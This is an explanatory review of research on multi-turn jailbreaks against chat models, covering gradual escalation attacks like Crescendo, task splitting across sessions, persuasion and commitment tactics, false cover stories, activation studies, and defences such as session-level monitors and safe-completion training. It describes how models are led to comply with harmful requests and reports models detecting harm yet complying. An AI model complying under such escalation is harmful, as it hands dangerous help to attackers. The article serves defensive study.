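# Recognising hidden harmful intent in multi-turn jailbreaks: defences, directions and unsolved problems

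## What a multi-turn jailbreak is and what recognising intent requires

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to give help its safety rules forbid. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, gives instructions for building weapons as an example. A multi-turn jailbreak does this over several messages. Each message may look harmless, and may well be harmless on its own, but harm comes from the combined replies or from where the conversation ends up.

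These attacks are hard to stop because the user's intent is latent, meaning that the user does not state it and a model or safeguard has to infer it from the conversation or from something outside it. The same words can serve opposite purposes. In an example from the *Report*, a user asks about key weaknesses in national strategies for responding to biological threats. A good answer would help a student or a health official, but it would also help someone planning an attack. One such question reveals almost nothing about the user's intent. A series of them might reveal more, although biosecurity researchers also ask many such questions in their ordinary work.

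### How a chat model receives a conversation

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text in response to text. One user message and the model's reply to it make a turn, and one continuous conversation makes a session. The model itself retains nothing between turns. The software around it supplies the earlier messages again each time. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, describes every request as independent and stateless, and under Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* developers likewise send the full history with every call. (Anthropic has a newer option, still in beta, that stores the conversation for a short time so that developers need to send only the new messages.)

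*Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-turn interaction, represents a conversation as a trajectory, a sequence q₁, r₁, q₂, r₂ and so on, where q is what the model receives and r is its reply. Each reply comes from a probability distribution that depends on the whole history up to that point. So at the tenth turn a model normally has the first nine in its input, and if it misses a purpose that has built up over those turns, it has usually made poor use of evidence it had. However, a very long conversation may not fit into the model's input, in which case the software cuts or summarises it, and a new session ordinarily starts with no history.

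The survey also separates fixed transcripts, where the next message is the same whatever the model answers, from real interaction, where it depends on the last reply. This matters for multi-turn jailbreaks because an attacker reads each refusal or partial answer and adjusts. The conversation history can also be unreliable. Anthropic's interface lets developers write the earlier "assistant" messages themselves, so a model's apparent agreement three turns ago may be text that the model never produced.

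### Refusal, monitors and the cost of caution

Developers build one layer of defence into the model through training. They use reinforcement learning from human feedback to train it towards replies that human raters prefer. They also use adversarial training, in which they construct attacks, including jailbreaks, and train the model to handle them properly. The visible result is that the model refuses to help. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, adversarial training makes models harder to misuse, but developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new failures.

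Other safeguards sit outside the model. One is a monitor, a separate system that can flag or block exchanges and can catch what the model's training missed. Depending on its design, it reads the user's messages, the replies, or the model's written reasoning or internal activations. The company running the service can then log the exchange, filter it, flag the activity or shut the system down. Because each safeguard has limits, the *Report* notes that preventing certain harms may take several independent layers, so that if one fails, others remain in place.

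Defences can also fail through over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. For a monitor, the corresponding measure is the false-positive rate, the share of innocent conversations it flags. A system that refused everything would stop every jailbreak but be useless, so a claim about blocked attacks means little without a count of the ordinary users who were turned away.

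### From single prompts to whole conversations

Developers first built these safeguards for single prompts, and researchers first tested them that way. The trouble with this became public in 2024.

In April of that year Microsoft published *How Microsoft discovers and mitigates evolving attacks against AI guardrails*, which describes an attack its researchers had found and named Crescendo. The attack moved by small steps and could usually reach its goal in fewer than ten turns. Microsoft's standard prompt filter read one message at a time and could not detect it, because no individual prompt was a threat and keywords were not enough. Each request also gave the model under attack little sign of harmful intent, since it built on the model's previous reply and asked for only slightly more. Microsoft then passed the whole prior conversation to its existing detectors, and reports that this change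 alone made the attack significantly less effective, though it gives no figures. It also added a separate AI system trained on examples of attacks, reasoning that malicious instructions to the chatbot would not influence this second system.

Four months later, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) measured how well defences withstand multi-turn attacks by people in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. They worked with experienced red teamers, people who attack a system to find its faults. Researchers usually measure such attacks by attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful goals for which an attack obtains a harmful answer within a stated budget. The team tested four published defences, applied to a small open model, on 240 harmful goals from HarmBench, a standard test set. Each red teamer had up to 30 minutes per goal. Human reviewers and then a language model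 checked the claimed successes.

Against three of the defences, the human ASR was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the pooled ASR of six automated attacks. Against the fourth, whose developers had reported a 0% ASR for automated attacks, people reached 70.4%. About 92% of the successful attacks took more than one turn.

These results show that a defence with a near-perfect score could still fail against a patient person, but not how much of the gap came from the extra turns. The red teamers were skilled as well as free to keep talking, and nobody asked them to try with a single message. Li and colleagues also tested the defences without any separate monitor, and they urge caution in comparing the human and automated rates.

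Several widely used safety benchmarks still consist of one prompt and one reply, as Conley and Chang (2026) point out in *Proprietary Problems*, a study from the networking and security company Cisco. They ran both single-turn and multi-turn tests on 15 closed models. GPT-5.4's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 2.74% on single prompts to 24.68% under multi-turn attack, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 18.10% to 73.35%, but the ASR of Amazon's Nova Lite was almost 35 points lower under multi-turn attack. A single-turn ASR is thus a poor guide to the multi-turn one, which may be higher or lower. Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters that a finished product would add, and most of the companies have since released newer models.

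More recent testing shows that jailbreak defences in general are similarly uneven. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, covers requests about weapons and offensive hacking. Some systems resisted every family of jailbreak in its tests, while others had many vulnerabilities.

### The attack as a loop

By August 2026 the literature held dozens of multi-turn methods under as many names. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reduce them to one loop. ("SoK" stands for systematisation of knowledge, the security field's term for a paper that puts existing work in order.) The loop has an attacker, a model under attack and a judge. The attacker begins with a harmful target T and a budget of N turns. At turn t:

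1. The attacker chooses or revises a strategy, σₜ, in the light of the previous strategy and the history so far, Hₜ₋₁.
2. From T, σₜ and Hₜ₋₁ the attacker writes the next message, qₜ.
3. The model produces a reply, rₜ, from qₜ and Hₜ₋₁. The new message and reply join the history, which becomes Hₜ.
4. The judge takes an output Oₜ from the history (in the simplest case, just the latest reply) and scores it against the target: sₜ = J(Oₜ, T).

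The attack succeeds at the first turn where sₜ reaches a preset threshold. If that never happens within N turns, it fails.

The attacker uses T to write messages and the judge uses it to score the result, but in step 3 the model has only the message qₜ and the history Hₜ₋₁. Recognising latent intent means estimating T from these two, when most of the people who could have written the same messages have no harmful target.

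The review distinguishes a deployed monitor from a judge because the monitor, like the model, is not given a target. A judge is used in an experiment, where it is given the target in advance and only has to decide whether an output meets it. A monitor works on live traffic, and its decisions affect real users. A program that scores well as a judge could still be a bad monitor, because deciding whether a text fulfils a known goal is much easier than deciding whether a harmful goal is present.

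The meaning of an ASR also depends on the judge's rules. In the review's own experiments, a language model scored replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a jailbreak. A target counted as broken if any reply within the budget reached that score. Under a rule like this, further attempts can raise the ASR but never lower it, so two ASRs are comparable only if their budgets are comparable.

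### Four ways to organise intent, and how much a safeguard must read

The review sorts attacks by the place in the loop where the attacker arranges the harmful purpose.

- Escalating a dialogue: the attacker shapes the conversation so that harmless early turns make a later request look like a natural continuation. The review also puts decomposition within one conversation here, meaning the division of a harmful task into parts that each look innocent.
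- Revising a strategy: the attacker keeps the target fixed and works on the route to it. The route may be a schedule drawn up beforehand, a search guided by feedback, or a plan that another language model keeps rewriting.
- Branching into several attempts: the attacker pursues the same target along several related conversations and uses what happens in one to steer the others.
- Splitting across sessions: each isolated session receives one innocent-looking part of the task, and the attacker puts the answers together elsewhere.

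Evidence of the purpose appears in a different place in each arrangement, so the review distinguishes three observation scopes, based on how much a monitor has to read to recognise that purpose. At turn level, the monitor reads only the current message, the reply and their immediate context. At session level, it reads the full dialogue. At cross-session level, it can link several sessions or branches and analyse them together. Detecting escalation and strategy revision commonly requires the session level. Detecting branching requires reading related attempts side by side, and detecting splitting requires linking sessions that may have nothing visible in common, which is itself a practical problem.

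Li, Wulianghai and colleagues coded 45 methods in this way. A method could have several labels; Crescendo, for instance, counts as both escalation and strategy revision. Their method-by-method list has 40 methods under escalation, 32 under strategy revision, 8 under branching and 3 under splitting. Two reviewers working independently agreed on 40 of the 45 assignments and settled the rest by discussion.

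The same list records the smallest scope that would expose each method's intent. For 28 of them it is the session, for 11 it is several linked sessions or branches, and for 6 a single turn is enough. So a filter that reads one message at a time is not helpless against everything that goes by the name of multi-turn attack, but on this coding it lacks the necessary evidence for 39 methods out of 45. (These are methods that researchers have published. How often people with real harmful aims use each kind is another matter, and the list has no bearing on it.)

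An adequate scope is necessary but not sufficient. A chat model usually has the whole session in its input, yet multi-turn attacks still succeed against it. Controlled experiments in the same review suggest that the order of the conversation matters, not just its length.

Three tasks remain once the evidence is available, and a system can do well at one and badly at another. First, it has to infer the user's purpose from the course of the conversation. Often it can only estimate a probability, because innocent people hold similar conversations. Second, it has to decide what to answer, which depends on more than that probability. A model that is unsure about the user may still be able to give a safe and useful partial answer, and some information is too dangerous to give even to a user who almost certainly means well. Third, a person or a monitor has to decide when to intervene. Waiting until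 the end of the conversation gives the best evidence but may be too late to prevent the damaging reply, while intervening at the first odd question stops many people who were about to ask something ordinary. The review suggests a monitor that updates its risk estimate with every turn and escalates the case for review once the accumulated evidence crosses a threshold. Its designers would have to test how early and how steadily it decides, as well as how often it is right.

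## Why models lose track of a harmful purpose during a conversation

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a model can miss a harmful purpose even when its input includes the whole conversation. Safety training may teach a model to recognise harm only when a single request states it. The model's earlier replies may make the next step look like a natural continuation, or the model may tend to stay consistent with its earlier compliance. It may also make poor use of the early part of a long dialogue. Several of these causes can operate at once, and few experiments separate their effects.

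### Safety training on single requests

Much safety training pairs one request with one good reply, often a refusal. A model can learn to recognise openly harmful requests from these pairs without learning to combine clues across messages. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for comparing multi-turn attacks, describes many safety mechanisms as most reliable when harmful intent is explicit and confined to one turn.

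A defence called circuit breakers has been much less effective against a multi-turn attack than against single-turn ones. It fine-tunes a model on single harmful exchanges so that harmful content produces internal states very different from those of the original model, which derails the reply. Its developers reported an average attack success rate (ASR) of 3.8% on single-turn attacks that were absent from the training. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Crescendo, a gradual attack that Microsoft described in 2024, had an ASR of 54.2% against a model with this defence and 64.2% against the same model without it.

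*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) reports a similar result for small models that take images as well as text. After safety training on single-turn data, one model scored 73.20 for safety on single requests and 26.94 in multi-turn tests. Another model's score fell from 73.53 to 23.81.

These comparisons change the attack along with the number of turns, so a stronger attack could account for part of the drop. Not everyone accepts that multi-turn safety needs multi-turn training examples. *TRACE* (2026), a method for making models safer in conversations, trains on 400 single requests and no dialogues. It relies on the explicit assumption that the effect of this training will carry over to conversations. If that assumption holds, the shortage of multi-turn examples is at most part of the explanation.

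### Earlier replies and the order of the conversation

A model might lose track of a harmful purpose because each reply goes slightly further than the last, so another small step fits the pattern. The length of the conversation alone might also weaken the model's caution. The August 2026 review by Li and colleagues calls these explanations the organisation hypothesis and the accumulation hypothesis, and reports two experiments meant to distinguish them.

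In the first, the attacker pursued the same harmful goals in three ways: asking directly, repeating the refused request with small changes of wording, or starting from safe related topics and escalating. The ASRs were:

| Model | Asked directly | Request repeated | Organised escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
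| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repetition controls for length because it produces a conversation about as long as the escalating one, but without building up to the request. It raised the success rate by only 2 to 6 percentage points over the direct request, while escalation raised it by 39 to 62, so extra turns alone don't explain most of escalation's effect.

The control has a weakness, though. A conversation made of repeated requests fills up with refusals, and one that escalates fills up with helpful answers. A history of refusals may itself make the next refusal more likely, so the comparison matches the length of the context but not its tone. (Asking again in a fresh conversation, with no refusals in view, would be a different test.)

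The second experiment comes closer to a fair comparison. The attacker asked a fixed number of preliminary questions before the harmful one, and the researchers varied only their order and how harmful they were.

| Model | Rising | Mild throughout | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13b | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
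| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

On Llama-3, the attack worked far better with questions in rising order of harm than with a run of mild questions, which again supports organisation as the explanation. On Vicuna-7b the two worked equally well, so accumulated harmless context was enough. Vicuna-7b resisted much better when the questions came in random order, perhaps because an openly harmful question near the start gave it something to refuse, but the experiment did not test this.

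So both hypotheses are partly right, to degrees that depend on the model. Li and colleagues conclude only that organisation contributes something beyond the volume of context, which seems right. They also name recency, shifts of attention and conversational consistency as weaknesses that such attacks exploit, but their experiments do not separate the effects of these. Most of the models are old (Vicuna dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024), and the balance between the two explanations may well be different in current systems.

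### Consistency with what the model has agreed to

People who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one later. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect, and language models show something that looks like it.

The best evidence comes from *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested seven principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. They used three reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Every conversation included a request for help making one of six regulated substances. For each principle, the researchers wrote a prompt that used it and a control prompt that did not. They ran each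 combination of prompt, substance and model 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. A language model rated each answer as no, partial or full compliance, and its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters.

Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% overall. Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a persuasion principle, and significantly in 19. Commitment, where the model first answers an easier, related request, raised compliance the most, from 47% to 83%.

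The team chose substances on which the models neither always refused nor always complied, so the 35.3% is not a general failure rate. In the published example of the commitment technique, the control is the harmful question with no earlier exchange. The persuasive version has an extra turn, an established technical topic, and a reply in which the model cooperated, and any of these could have produced some of the rise. An unrelated earlier exchange in the control would have helped to isolate the effect of commitment.

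Meincke and colleagues say they do not know exactly why persuasion works on models. Their most plausible explanation is that models learn social patterns from human writing, such as following through on commitments, and that training on human feedback then rewards agreeable behaviour. The models sometimes identified the tactic in their written reasoning, as in "The user is trying to butter me up", but persuasion could still work on models that reasoned.

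In successful Crescendo attacks, the content of the conversation history seems to matter more than who wrote it, at least in the handful of conversations Bullwinkel and colleagues studied. They pasted the whole history of each conversation into a single user message, so that nothing marked the earlier replies as the model's own, and the attack generally still worked. This is evidence against the idea that the attack depends on the model's sense of having already agreed, because removing the sign of who had agreed should then have weakened it.

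### Weaker use of early context

Models also do worse on harmless tasks when the instructions are spread over several turns. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on six kinds of ordinary writing and programming-style tasks, giving the instructions either all at once or in pieces. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces. The models' best efforts got somewhat worse, but most of the loss was in reliability, and a model that went wrong during a conversation did not recover. By analogy, a model that settles early on an innocent reading of a conversation may fail to revise it when later messages suggest a harmful purpose, though the study did not test harmful requests.

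Researchers dispute the cause. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem is a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than a loss of capability. A training method from *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) fits that view. A model that has the complete instructions in one message teaches a copy of itself that receives them in pieces. Small open models trained this way reached 92 to 100% of their single-turn performance, so the ability was still there. When the paper appeared in May 2026, even frontier models still performed worse when instructions were spread over several turns.

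This is mildly encouraging for safety, since it suggests that training can improve how a model combines information from different turns. But a user with a harmful purpose has good reason to withhold the missing detail, which an ordinary user will usually supply because they want the model to understand.

Length alone is a less likely cause in ordinary chats. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) by padding their input with up to 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In preliminary runs, performance deteriorated markedly from about 100,000 tokens of padding. A Crescendo attack of under ten turns is far shorter than that, though length may matter more for long-running agents.

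### Failing to detect harm, or detecting it and complying

When a model answers a harmful request, it may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it and complied anyway. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of harmful requests written in code, points out that these failures need different remedies. A model that misses the harm needs more or better safety data, but if it detects the harm, developers need to repair the link between detection and behaviour. Researchers cannot distinguish the two cases from refusal rates, so they look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token.

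The usual method is to average the activations over many harmful requests, average them over many harmless ones, and subtract:

v = mean(activations | harmful) − mean(activations | harmless)

The result is a direction, and how far a new activation points along it is used to measure harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that this measurement depends on where in the prompt the activation is taken. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, group by whether the model will refuse.

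To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions were distinct, the researchers added each one to the activations for harmless requests and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Some jailbreak prompts lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high, so in those cases the model detected the harm and still complied.

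The test result is ambiguous because models also say "No" when they refuse. Pushing a model towards refusal could make it answer "No" regardless of how it judged the request. When a reader raised this, the team agreed that the refusal direction may mostly elicit refusal words rather than a decision to decline.

An attack that supplies the beginning of the model's reply shows even more clearly that a model can detect harm and still comply. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), this attack cut a small model's refusal rate from 100% to 3% while the internal harm signal stayed at full strength. However, the probe that measured this signal detected 97% of harmful requests phrased like its training examples but only 49% of those phrased differently.

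All of this concerns single prompts. For conversations, the two most relevant studies appear to contradict each other.

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a classifier on a model's activations from single exchanges, where it was more than 99% accurate. They then applied it to the final, harmful reply of five Crescendo conversations, varying how many earlier turns the model had in its input. The reply's text stayed the same, but the classifier labelled fewer of its tokens harmful as more history was included. With the full conversation, the reply looked more benign than harmful. When the researchers replaced the history with a blunt statement of the goal, the same reply looked much more harmful. This suggests that the model fails to detect the harm. Hiding the model's own earlier replies made the final reply look more harmful in some conversations but made little difference in others, so those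 replies are only part of the cause. The user's mild wording probably accounts for much of the rest.

Husieva and Alvarez (2026) found nearly the reverse in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*. They ran three kinds of attack, including Crescendo, on three open models and took readings at the end of the user's messages. Harmful conversations became easier to distinguish from benign ones as the turns went on. They were easiest to distinguish when the model had the full history, which suggests that these models carry the relevant information forward. But the harm direction was only weakly aligned with the direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones, which the study used as a stand-in for refusal. The models therefore seem to detect harm without refusing.

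The difference in training data may explain much of the conflict. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their classifier only on single exchanges. Husieva and Alvarez got their best readings from a direction learned from the final turns of multi-turn conversations, and a direction learned from single requests was less dependable. So the harm may be present in the activations in a form that a single-turn detector misses, and refusal behaviour learned from single requests could miss it for the same reason. If so, it is too strong to say that the model "detects" the harm, because a researcher with labelled examples can extract the information but the model may never use it to judge whether a request is harmful.

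Bullwinkel and colleagues used only one model and a hardened version of it, and acknowledge that their classifier may have picked up some difference other than harmfulness. Husieva and Alvarez report only correlations, and note that later messages in an attack may simply be more explicit.

Indirect wording can hide a harmful purpose even in a single message. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote each of 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness, keeping the aim the same. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions at least once in eight tries, and 340 of the indirect ones. Its internal harm reading was lower for the softer versions, so it answered them largely because it failed to detect the harm. Multi-turn attacks also rely on indirect wording, since earlier turns supply what the last message leaves out. Some of what looks like an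 effect of conversation may therefore be an effect of phrasing. The same weakness affects detectors built on these internal signals.

Different attacks can also make the model fail in different ways. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found this with three kinds of jailbreak. One that gave the model a persona suppressed refusal but left the harm signal intact. One that reworded the request suppressed the harm signal, and one that disguised the request as computer code suppressed both. For the first two, the harm signal came back strongly while the model was writing its answer, too late for it to change course.

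Chua and colleagues propose fine-tuning the model so that the harm and refusal signals rise together, both when it reads a request and when it writes a reply. On Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the average attack success rate (ASR) over four attacks from 43.0% to 9.2%, with little or no increase in over-refusal. Crescendo was not among the four, so the method's effect on gradual escalation is unknown. The method also needs a harm signal to strengthen. Requests disguised as code produced hardly any, and their ASR fell only from 35% to 29%. Chua and colleagues suggest including such requests when computing the harm and refusal directions, but they leave open what to do when a model shows no harm signal for either the request or its own answer.

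## What to answer when the user's purpose cannot be known

Even a model that made perfect use of the conversation could not always detect the user's purpose, because people with different purposes can send the same messages. For example, a computer security student and a thief may ask the same series of questions, word for word, about how attackers get past a certain kind of login.

### How much a conversation can prove

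Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts a limit on what the text can establish. Let M stand for a malicious user, I for an innocent one and C for the conversation. Then:

P(M | C) / P(I | C) = [P(C | M) / P(C | I)] × [P(M) / P(I)]

The last bracket is the prior odds, the ratio of malicious to innocent users before the conversation starts. The bracket before it is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a malicious user is to produce this conversation than an innocent one.

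Suppose 1 user in 1,000 is malicious, and a malicious user is 50 times as likely as an innocent one to have a certain conversation. The odds that someone having that conversation is malicious are then 50 to 999, a probability of about 4.8%, so about 20 of every 21 people who have it are innocent. For malice to be as likely as not, a malicious user would have to be 999 times as likely as an innocent one to have the conversation. These numbers are only illustrative, and the true share of malicious users surely differs between a homework app and a hacking tool.

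Over several turns, the likelihood ratio is a product with one factor per turn:

P(C | M) / P(C | I) = ∏ₜ P(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁, M) / P(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁, I)

As in the attack loop, qₜ is the message at turn t and Hₜ₋₁ is the history before it. The model's replies cancel out because they depend on the model's input, not on the user's hidden purpose. Weak signs can add up, so it makes sense to read the whole session. Six messages that are each twice as likely from a malicious user give a ratio of 64. But if an attacker writes at every turn exactly what an innocent user might write, every factor is 1 and the probability stays at the prior 0.1% however long the conversation runs.

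Even an attacker who imitates an innocent user perfectly has to ask for something useful, and the request reveals their intent if no innocent person would make it. The hard cases are subjects such as security testing and virology, where innocent people want the same details as attackers. People in the field call such information dual-use.

What to answer depends on the possible damage and benefit as well as the probability of malice. Let p be the probability of malice, D the extra damage a malicious user could do with the answer, and B its benefit to an innocent user. If the only choices are a full answer and none, refusing is better when pD > (1 − p)B. When p is 4.8%, the damage must be more than about 20 times the benefit, and when p is 0.1%, more than 999 times. Help with a disease that could spread worldwide might meet even the second threshold, while help with guessing a weak password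 probably doesn't meet the first. So a developer can reasonably refuse a request that almost certainly comes from an innocent person, but doing so usually denies an innocent user the benefit, and there are other options.

### Refusing, or asking a question

A refusal gives a malicious user nothing and needs only a rule for when to refuse. That rule can be very unstable if it depends on how threatening a request sounds. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests for the same technical details about setting off a firework charge, one worded in a way that slightly more strongly suggested harm. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to refuse, turned that one down and answered the other in full, with figures. The refusal protected nobody, since anyone could get the same facts by phrasing the question more neutrally.

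The model could instead ask what the information is for. The answer helps only if innocent and malicious users would answer differently, and few questions in a chat meet that condition. "I'm a student" lowers the probability of malice only to the extent that malicious users are less likely to say it, and they can easily lie about it. Real attackers have falsely told models that they had permission for what they were doing.

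Questions are better at finding out what the user needs, which is often less than they asked for. Someone locked out of their own account needs the recovery procedure, not a survey of ways to break in. A careless attacker may also admit their aim. If a later request doesn't fit the user's answer, that counts as evidence of harmful intent. For example, a user who said they were a student revising for an exam has no obvious reason to ask about a named company's servers.

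Asking users about their purpose adds a turn to the conversation and requires honest users to give up some privacy. Someone who asks about poisons because they fear a relative may not want to explain themselves to a chatbot. Asking also gives a patient attacker another chance to build a false story, so a model that asks and then accepts any answer may be less safe than one that never asks.

### Judging the answer instead of the user

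OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-5 in August 2025. It used safe-completion training, which focuses on whether the answer would be safe to give and relies much less on guessing who is asking. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a short public account, explains the reasoning with the firework question. The user might be preparing a holiday display, working on a school project or building explosives, so a model that can only comply or refuse will respond wrongly to some of these people.

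Training has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives a request together with the written safety policy for that kind of request, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. Another model filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone, without the policy in front of it. The model learns to choose among three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. (TRACE, the training method mentioned earlier, also has three levels of action.)

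The second stage is reinforcement learning. Two reward models score each response, and the reward is the product of their scores:

r = h × s

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The safety score s is 1 for a response that fully follows the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and something in between for a minor or borderline one. The helpfulness score h can be high in two ways: the response may do what the user asked, or it may serve the user's wider goals through safe alternatives and a well-explained refusal. Some invented scores for one dual-use request show what the product rewards:

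| Response | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General answer with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same, with one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

A dangerous answer gets no reward, however useful it is, and a bare refusal gets almost none, so training favours the most useful answer that is still safe. The last row shows a possible weakness. Because the formula multiplies the two scores, an answer with a small violation can score higher than a safe one if it is sufficiently more helpful. How often that happens depends on how strictly the safety model scores borderline content.

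OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The old test was whether the user seemed to want advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new test is whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier, for example through step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting or the disclosure of sensitive data. For instance, the model may describe car thieves' well-known tactics only in broad terms.

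The user's purpose still matters in one case, when they state a clear intention to do harm. The model should then decline to give even general information that it would give anyone else. Few innocent people announce a plan to blow up a building, so the announcement is strong evidence of harmful intent. A claim of good purpose is weaker evidence because anyone can make it.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four responses per prompt from each model. They compared two versions of a smaller model that were meant to differ only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, but those models differ in many ways, so that result can't be attributed to safe-completion training alone.

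In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made responses to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. The safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained model on malicious prompts about illicit activity, though the researchers think the additional failures were probably minor. GPT-5 Thinking's safety rate was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

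Helpfulness scores rose for every kind of prompt, and most of all for malicious ones, by more than one point on a four-point scale. The researchers scored helpfulness only on safe responses and gave bare refusals the lowest mark. A refusal with safety advice or a lawful alternative scored higher without helping anyone do harm.

The new models' failures were less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison on the same prompts, safety was unchanged and helpfulness rose by about half a point.

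A model did most of this grading, and it assessed safety using the same OpenAI policy that the new models were trained on. The researchers therefore also asked people outside the company to compare pairs of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without showing them the policy. Three to five people judged each pair.

| | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: judged safe | 87% | 90% |
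| Controlled pair: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: judged safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

Ties account for the rest of the helpfulness judgements. Yuan and colleagues treat the controlled pair as equally safe, so the result for that pair is a large gain in helpfulness with no loss of safety.

People with a good reason to want the detail lose out. GPT-5 declined to give figures for the firework question and offered to draw up a list of questions for the manufacturer, so a licensed professional would have got more help from o3.

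The evaluation also used a fixed set of prompts, so no attacker adapted their messages to the new model's answers. Wang, Sycara and Xie (2026), in *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception*, object that an attacker can still draw out harmful detail by building up a false benign purpose over several turns. They report high success rates against GPT-5 Thinking and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also found cases where the model did not directly answer the harmful question but revealed other harmful information. A test that checks only for a direct answer would count those cases as successful defences.

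OpenAI's defenders could reply that this shows a failure to apply the principle, not a fault in it, because a cover story would make no difference if the model judged only the answer. That is true, but the model writes its answer after reading the cover story, and even the reward models in training receive the prompt along with the response. Judging an answer entirely apart from its context may not be possible, or even desirable, since the context often determines what the answer would enable. The finding that failures are milder doesn't meet the objection either, because it comes from ordinary traffic and not from people trying to get the worst answer they can. The success rates that Wang and colleagues report may not hold today, since both models they name have had several successors.

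Some later work still has the model either comply or refuse, but tries to make refusals more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model towards explanations and constructive alternatives once it has decided not to comply. This helps innocent users whose requests are refused, but it doesn't solve the problem of deciding which requests to refuse.

### Sending the request to a weaker model

A company with several models can let a less capable one answer. The user still gets help, though not the best available, and an attacker gets only what the weaker model can provide. The company needs a fallback model whose help is not too dangerous and a classifier to decide which requests to send to it. The classifier can choose them by subject, which is much easier to recognise than purpose.

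Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June announcement of two models, describes a system that sends flagged requests to a different model. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general release and has classifiers that detect requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a rival model on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that some flagged requests were harmless.

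Most of the flagged sessions must have been innocent if malicious users are rare. Suppose 1 session in 1,000 is malicious, and the classifiers catch all of those but flag 5% of sessions overall. Then 98% of the flagged sessions are innocent. The fallback also affects some users much more than others. Someone planning a holiday might never encounter it, while a biologist would have encountered it constantly at launch, because Anthropic diverted most requests about biology and chemistry.

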